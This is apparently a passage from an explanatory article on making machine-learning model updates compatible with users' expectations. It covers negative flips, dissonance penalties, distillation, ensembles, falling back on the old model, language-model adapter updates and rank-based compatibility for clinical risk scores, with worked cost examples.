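Her threshold for accepting a prediction is 80%. If 8 of the 12 predictions she newly declines are right (67%), her lower acceptance leaves the team better off. If 11 of the 12 are right (92%), it leaves the team worse off.

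Comparing her earnings before and after the update would mix the effect of the new model with the effect of her changed behavior. The hospital could instead take the pre-update acceptance rate for each kind of patient and calculate what would have happened if doctors had kept accepting the new model's predictions at those rates. The difference between this estimate and the actual results is the effect of the change in acceptance.

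Outcomes can be hard to interpret. If the model predicts that a patient will be readmitted, the doctor enrolls him in the support program, and he stays well, the prediction may have been wrong or the program may have worked. The hospital could avoid this problem by testing the model on records from before the program began. That would show how reliable the model is for each kind of patient, and the hospital could then check whether acceptance has fallen most where reliability is low. The old records would be a poor guide if the patients or their care had changed much since then.

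Acceptance rates also don't measure some of the harm from lost trust. A doctor who starts checking every prediction may still accept nearly all of them but spend more time on each patient. The hospital should therefore record how long decisions take. It should also repeat its measurements over several months. In the betting experiment, participants who saw seven or nine confident errors later became better at judging the AI's answers, but their bets hardly recovered.

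To find out whether trust itself has fallen, the hospital would probably have to ask its doctors. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from records of how people had used an AI, but couldn't reliably identify when trust was very low or very high. A short trust rating after each shift could help separate lost trust from other causes of lower acceptance, such as a lighter workload.

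## What it costs to make predictions stable

If doctors start rejecting good predictions after an update, the hospital might ask the developer to make the next version more stable. The developer can change how the new model is trained, average several models, or keep the old model running beside the new one. These options reduce accuracy, require more computing power or prevent some of the corrections the update would have made. Alternatively, the hospital can accept the changes and help its doctors find the new errors.

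### Penalizing new errors during training

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The usual loss ignores what the previous model predicted. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, called dissonance, which equals the usual loss on cases the old model got right and zero on all other cases. Training then minimizes

total loss = L + k × D

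where L is the usual loss, D is the dissonance, and the developer chooses the weight k. At k = 1, an error on a case that the old model got right counts twice.

Suppose one candidate model fixes 15 of the old model's errors per 100 cases and adds 10 new ones, while another fixes six and adds two. If all errors count equally, the first is better, with a net gain of five against four. If new errors count double in training, the first scores 15 − 20 = −5 and the second scores 6 − 4 = 2. Training then favors the second model, which gets one fewer case right per 100 but makes eight fewer new errors.

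Bansal and colleagues varied the weight given to compatibility when training logistic regression on their three prediction tasks. The first gains in compatibility generally reduced performance only slightly, but the last gains reduced it much more. They also trained the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, which worked less well because the old model was less accurate and poorly calibrated.

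Yan and colleagues got the opposite result with large image classifiers. They trained the same network twice, first on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and then on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. One of their methods gives extra weight to cases the old model got right, which is mathematically the same as Bansal's dissonance term. Another, focal distillation, penalizes differences between the two models' raw scores, especially on those cases.

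| | Negative flips, ImageNet | Errors, ImageNet | Negative flips, iNaturalist | Errors, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | 6.4% | 30.3% | 7.8% | 41.1% |
| Extra weight on old right answers | 5.7% | 29.3% | 11.1% | 45.5% |
| Focal distillation | 2.4% | 30.5% | 2.7% | 41.8% |
| Average of several networks | 1.7% | 26.0% | 2.0% | 35.4% |

The extra weight barely helped on ImageNet and made things worse on iNaturalist. Yan and colleagues say it is hard to find a weight that is large enough to have an effect but doesn't make the network memorize the examples. Bansal and colleagues may have had more success because their models were smaller. A logistic regression can't fit every training example, so the weights on the examples determine which ones it gets wrong, whereas a large network can fit nearly all of them regardless of how they are weighted. Imitating the old model's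 scores gives the network additional information, such as which wrong label ranked second.

Distillation, the general method of training one model to reproduce another's output, makes the trade-off explicit. Adam and colleagues write the loss as

(1 − α) × (loss against the true labels) + α × (loss against the old model's predictions)

At α = 0 the old model has no influence on the new one, and at α = 1 the new model learns only to copy the old one, including its mistakes. Values in between reduce negative flips, but the new model learns less from the new data as α rises.

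Copying is also difficult because a network's predictions change during training. Adam and colleagues cite a finding that a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, learned only about 15,000 of the 50,000 training images without later getting them wrong. A new model can therefore match the old one on a case and then stop matching it later in the same training run.

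Adam and colleagues tried to prevent this with a small network and 1,000 photographs of house numbers. They adjusted every training step so that, to a first approximation, it didn't increase the loss on any image. This prevented many, but not all, of the negative flips during training. They concluded that it would be better to train the new model without this constraint and fall back on the old one when necessary.

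### Averaging several copies

Much of the change in predictions between model versions comes from randomness in training, and averaging can cancel some of it. A developer can train an ensemble, which is m copies of a network trained with different random seeds, and average their predicted probabilities.

Wang and colleagues prove that an ensemble's probabilities change no more between versions than those of its members do on average. For a given case, let sⱼ be the list of probabilities from copy j before retraining and s′ⱼ the list afterwards. Let o and o′ be the averages over all m copies. Then

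‖o − o′‖ = ‖(1/m) Σ (sⱼ − s′ⱼ)‖ ≤ (1/m) Σ ‖sⱼ − s′ⱼ‖

The equality holds because the difference between two averages is the average of the differences. The inequality holds because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths (the triangle inequality). For example, if retraining raises one copy's estimate of a patient's risk by ten points and lowers another's by ten, their average stays the same.

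The theorem limits how much probabilities change, but the predicted label can still change. Suppose two copies of the model estimate a patient's risk of readmission at 90% and 20%, and retraining lowers those estimates to 80% and 10%. Neither copy's label changes, but the average falls from 55% to 45%, which changes the ensemble's label.

The theorem also doesn't establish how much averaging helps. If the changes in the copies are independent and as likely to go up as down, averaging m copies divides the typical change by the square root of m, so with 20 copies it is about 22% of the change in a single copy. But new data can push all the copies in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that part of the change.

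Wang and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on growing sets of data. Two versions of a single network gave the same answer on 85.4% of images. Combining 20 networks raised agreement to 92.8%, but training took 20 times as long. They also developed a faster method that saves several copies of the network during each training run and keeps the better ones. It reached 93.0% agreement and took three times as long to train as a single network. Both methods must run 20 networks for every prediction.

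Ensembles also make fewer errors, so fewer negative flips are possible. Adam and colleagues, citing earlier research, attribute most of the reduction in flips to this higher accuracy. The results from Yan and colleagues suggest that most of it has another cause, at least when only chance differs between the versions. On ImageNet, averaging reduced errors by 14% and negative flips by 74%. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where the training data also grew, averaging 20 networks reduced errors by 23% and roughly halved the negative flips, from about 6% of cases to 3%.

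A hospital that uses a single network can't get the full benefit at the next update, because these comparisons are between an old ensemble and a new one. An ensemble also takes much more computation to run. The ImageNet ensemble had 187 million parameters, compared with 12 million for one network.

### Keeping the old model

Adam and colleagues propose a cheaper approach, Accumulated Model Combination, which works with a model already in use. The developer trains the new model without any restrictions, keeps the old one, and runs both on every case. In the basic version, one or more scores estimate how likely each model is to be right. The selection rule is:

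use the new model's prediction if it has the higher value on every score; otherwise use the old model's

The simplest score is the model's confidence. If the old model predicts readmission with 80% confidence and the new one predicts the opposite with 75%, the doctor sees the old prediction. Because the rule always picks one of the two predictions, any negative flip it causes is one the new model would have caused alone.

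Adam and colleagues also prove that, under assumptions that include perfect calibration, choosing the prediction with the higher confidence is at least as accurate as using the new model alone. A perfectly calibrated model's accuracy equals its average confidence. Because the rule always selects the higher confidence, its average confidence, and therefore its accuracy, can't be lower than the new model's.

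The last step requires the combined system to be calibrated too. Adam and colleagues write as if this followed from the calibration of the two models, but it doesn't. Suppose patients fall into two equal groups:

| | Old model: confidence | Old model: right | New model: confidence | New model: right | Rule uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 80% | 70% | 100% | Old model |
| Second group | 60% | 60% | 70% | 40% | New model |

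Both models are perfectly calibrated and 70% accurate, and the new model reports 70% confidence for every patient. But the rule picks the worse model in each group, so the combination is only 60% accurate.

This didn't happen in the experiments. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Method | Negative flips | Accuracy | Networks run per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
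| Plain retraining | 6.4% | 82.4% | 1 |
| Distillation | 4.4% | 83.4% | 1 |
| Ensemble | 2.2% | 86.9% | 7 |
| Old or new model, by confidence | 2.5% | 84.1% | 2 |
| Old or new model, by two scores | 2.0% | 83.9% | 2 |
| Learned combination | 0.6% | 82.5% | 2 |

The second score is the model's average confidence in its final answer over the course of training. Requiring the new model to beat the old model on both scores prevents more negative flips, but it also blocks some of the new model's corrections.

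The learned combination, which had the fewest flips, uses a very small network that takes both models' outputs and learns to predict the right label while staying close to the old model's predictions. It can give an answer that neither model gave, so the guarantee against additional flips does not apply. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, it was less accurate than plain retraining (48.9% against 49.6%), so Adam and colleagues left it out of their comparison of flips for that dataset.

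Running two models roughly doubles the computation for each prediction. This is still less than a third of the computation for running seven networks, and each update requires training only one large network instead of seven.

Adam and colleagues tested only one update, as is standard in this research. By the second update, the system that users know already combines the first two models. Falling back on it would mean running three models, then four after the next update, which could increase the running cost. If the developer kept only the latest two, predictions that had come from the first model could change without warning.

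### What fewer flips are worth

Developers often have to choose between an update with fewer negative flips and one with higher accuracy. The payoffs of the defect game, where accepting a right prediction earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one loses 16, give a rough way to compare them. Suppose the less stable update has F more negative flips per 100 cases but is G percentage points more accurate, and users need L cases to learn where its new errors are. By the same arithmetic as for a single update, it falls behind while they learn and then needs another

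5 × F / G × L cases

to catch up.

On iNaturalist, plain retraining caused 5.1 more flips per 100 images than focal distillation but was 0.7 points more accurate. Plain retraining would need about 35L cases to catch up. If L is 50 and a doctor sees 20 patients a week, that would take more than 80 weeks, so distillation is worth the lower accuracy.

Preventing the last few flips can reduce accuracy much more than preventing the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the learned combination had 1.4 fewer flips per 100 images than the two-score rule, but it was also 1.4 percentage points less accurate. The two-score rule would catch up after about 5L cases, or 12 weeks for the same doctor. The learned combination would therefore be the worse choice unless updates were frequent.

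These estimates assume that every negative flip falls on a prediction the user accepts and that she eventually learns where the new errors are. If the errors are too scattered to learn and she accepts every prediction, the more accurate update is better from the first day, because only accuracy matters.

### Language models

Companies often adapt a general language model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When a new base model comes out, they have to train a new adapter. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues proposed a way to make the new base model and adapter more compatible with the old pair.

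They first train an ordinary adapter for the new base model, then continue training it with guidance from both the old and new models. This further training keeps the adapter close to the new model when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) correctly, and pulls it toward the old model when it predicts incorrectly. Only the new base model and its adapter have to run afterwards, so answering users' requests takes no more computation than before.

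The method worked best when the old and new models were about equally accurate. In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, it reduced negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% of cases on a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts. Part of this reduction came from a rise in accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. But flips also fell from 52% to 41% of the number expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated, so the method did more than reduce errors overall.

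The method helped less when the new model was much better. In an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, two small Microsoft models, flips on the same test rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, the method lowered accuracy on school math from 30% to 27% and barely changed the flip rate. Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of the problems, so there were few right answers to preserve.

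Echterhoff and colleagues also tried using the old model as a guide only where it was right. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, this removed 20% of the negative flips, compared with 34% when they used the old model wherever the new adapter was wrong. The old model may be useful even where its first choice is wrong, because its probabilities still contain information about the alternatives. But a new model trained with the old one as a guide could also pick up the old model's biases, a risk that Echterhoff and colleagues mention but didn't study.

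In August 2026, Sheng and Lu tested a method that requires no further training. It estimates which requests are most likely to result in negative flips and sends those back to the old model. They compared several warning signs, including low confidence in the new model and large differences between the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same answer.

The best of these signs varied by task and by update. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler math, while comparing the two versions helped most often on harder math and code. Combining several comparisons between versions rarely improved on the best single comparison.

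The new model's confidence is also a worse predictor of lost answers in realistic conditions. Among general-knowledge questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model was less confident about a lost answer than a kept one in 82% to 85% of random pairs. But a developer doesn't know in advance which questions the old model gets right. When Sheng and Lu included all questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63% (chance is 50%). When the new model's confidence is low, both versions are often wrong, and falling back on the old model doesn't help.

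They then sent 10% of requests back to the old model in three tests. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Update and task | Negative flips repaired | New right answers lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school math | 12 of 45 | About 16 | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, code | 8 of 26 | About 8 | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, code | 5 of 17 | 2 | +1.8 points |

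The only clear gain comes from three extra problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the warning signs after seeing the results. For the math test, low confidence would have caught 18 flips instead of 12. A developer who had to choose a sign before the update could get worse results.

Comparing versions means running both models on each request and reading their internal probabilities. Sheng and Lu used open models because commercial services don't provide all the necessary data. A hospital that rents a model could still rerun an old test set after each update, but it would depend on the provider to keep the old version available. A fairly stable update, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, also leaves less to repair.

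### Risk scores without a fixed threshold

The methods so far treat each prediction as right or wrong, but many clinical models produce a risk score that doctors use to rank patients. The risk score at which a doctor acts can vary with the number of free beds or from one surgeon to another, so a compatibility score based on one threshold can be misleading. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example in which two models both rank every patient correctly, but their compatibility score is 50%, 75% or 100% depending on the threshold for the new model.

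They propose a measure that uses pairs of patients instead. Each pair has one patient who had the outcome, such as death in the hospital, and one who didn't. A model ranks the pair correctly if it gives the first patient the higher risk. Rank-based compatibility is then

(pairs both models rank correctly) / (pairs the old model ranked correctly)

In one of their examples, 11 patients are split five and six between those who have the outcome and those who don't, which makes 30 pairs with one patient from each group. The old model ranks 26 pairs correctly. The new model ranks 28 correctly but gets one of those 26 wrong, so compatibility is 25/26, or 96%. It could not have been lower than 24/26, because the new model gets only two pairs wrong in total.

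To train more compatible models, Ötles and colleagues add a penalty for pairs that the old model ranked correctly and the new one doesn't. They tested this by predicting hospital deaths from intensive-care records. Over 40 repetitions with one combination of settings, average compatibility rose from 94.7% to 96.6%, so the update lost about a third fewer of the correctly ranked pairs.

Ötles and colleagues conclude that developers can make predictions more stable without making the model worse at ranking patients. The share of all patient pairs ranked correctly fell by 0.9 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.1, so the data are compatible with both no loss and a substantial one. If the old model ranked 80% of pairs correctly, the average figures imply that, for every 100 pairs, the penalty preserved about 1.5 more of the old model's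 correct rankings but led to about 2.4 fewer corrections of its errors.

Ötles and colleagues say they haven't established how rank-based compatibility relates to users' mental models, so it's unclear whether doctors would notice the difference. A doctor who compares patients on a list might notice that two of them have changed places, but a doctor who sees patients separately has little chance of noticing. The measure also gives every pair of patients the same weight, even if both are at such high risk that they would get the same treatment.

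### Helping users find the new errors

A developer can also leave the predictions inconsistent and help users adjust. A notice that the model has changed may restore trust, as in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, but users also need to know which predictions to check. Training could teach them this directly.

Bansal and colleagues give several reasons why training users is often impractical. Frequent updates would require experts to spend time on repeated training. An update can change so many predictions that users would have a lot to relearn. The developer would also have to summarize the changes in terms people can understand, which is often impossible. They see training and compatible updates as complementary, because a more compatible update leaves users with less to learn.

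When the new errors can be summarized, a briefing could be worth a lot. In the earlier example of an incompatible update to the defect game, the user loses 3 cents per case until she finds the new errors. If a briefing helps her find them after 10 cases instead of 50, it saves her $1.20. Solving a case herself takes effort worth 4 cents, so the briefing is worthwhile if it takes less effort than solving 30 cases. The update also makes up for her initial losses after another 150 cases instead of 750. But a briefing can't do this if the new errors don't follow a pattern that people can recognize.

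The model's software can instead provide the information case by case. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 Americans to judge from census data whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants made 10 practice judgments and 40 that could earn them a bonus, and learned after each one whether they were right. Most had help from an AI that was right on 80% of cases.

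To find where the AI tended to fail, Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree on its right and wrong predictions. A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of simple questions. This one had 517 nodes, and participants didn't see it. One group saw, next to each prediction, how accurate the AI was on similar people, for example 82.5%. Another group saw the AI's own confidence.

| Help from the AI | Average share of correct decisions |
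|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did better than people working alone and better than the AI alone. Their improvement over people working alone is unlikely to be due to chance. Their leads of 3.5 and 2.5 points over participants who saw only the prediction are less certain.

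Both kinds of information also raised acceptance of the AI's predictions. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, these two groups accepted more of the AI's errors when the figure beside the prediction was high, but fewer when it was low. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the cases so that half of the errors came with a low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. The benefit in practice would depend on how often the figures are misleading, and the researchers' decision tree correctly distinguished the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones only 66% of the time.

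The AI never changed during this experiment. After an update, a developer could recalculate the accuracy figures for each group, so users wouldn't have to discover every new weakness through bad outcomes. This would work only if there were enough recent cases with known outcomes and users paid attention to the new figures instead of relying on their memory of the old model.

### From fewer flips to better teams

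Most of these methods have no results from real users. Adam et al., Yan et al., Wang et al., Echterhoff et al., Ötles et al., and Sheng and Lu tested their methods on datasets. Their results show that developers can reduce negative flips or change which answers users see, but not that people then accept more good predictions or make better decisions.

Bansal and colleagues came closest to making this connection when they showed that players in the defect game did better after a compatible update. But they designed that update by hand instead of producing it with the dissonance term. A real training method usually leaves some negative flips, which may be scattered and hard for users to learn.

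A direct test would give users time to learn the old model, then give one group an ordinary update and another an update made with one of these methods. A third group could get the ordinary update with a list of the kinds of cases on which the model had become worse. The researchers would measure which predictions users accepted and how much the human-AI teams gained. Comparing the groups would show whether it is better to spend money on stabilizing the model or on informing its users.

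Such a test should include cases on which users trusted the old model too much, because stability can make these mistakes last longer. Suppose a player in the defect game accepts every prediction on ten cases, although the old model gets only five of them right. She loses 60 cents. If she also accepted every prediction from a new model that gets nine right, she would earn 20 cents. Keeping the old answers on these cases therefore leaves her 80 cents worse off, which cancels the benefit of avoiding four negative flips elsewhere.

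The methods differ in how likely they are to preserve the old model's errors. Bansal's dissonance term applies only to cases the old model got right, so it does not encourage repeating old errors. Ordinary distillation copies both right and wrong predictions. Choosing between models by confidence is most likely to preserve an error when the old model is confidently wrong, and users may be especially inclined to trust the prediction in those cases.

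A similar problem arises when conditions change after the old model is trained. Adam and colleagues assume that the old and new data come from the same population. If a hospital introduces a treatment that prevents many readmissions, the old model may still assign a high risk of readmission to patients who no longer come back. A system that falls back on it would keep showing doctors these outdated predictions. The developer would need to check the old model against recent outcomes and stop using it for patients whose risks have changed.
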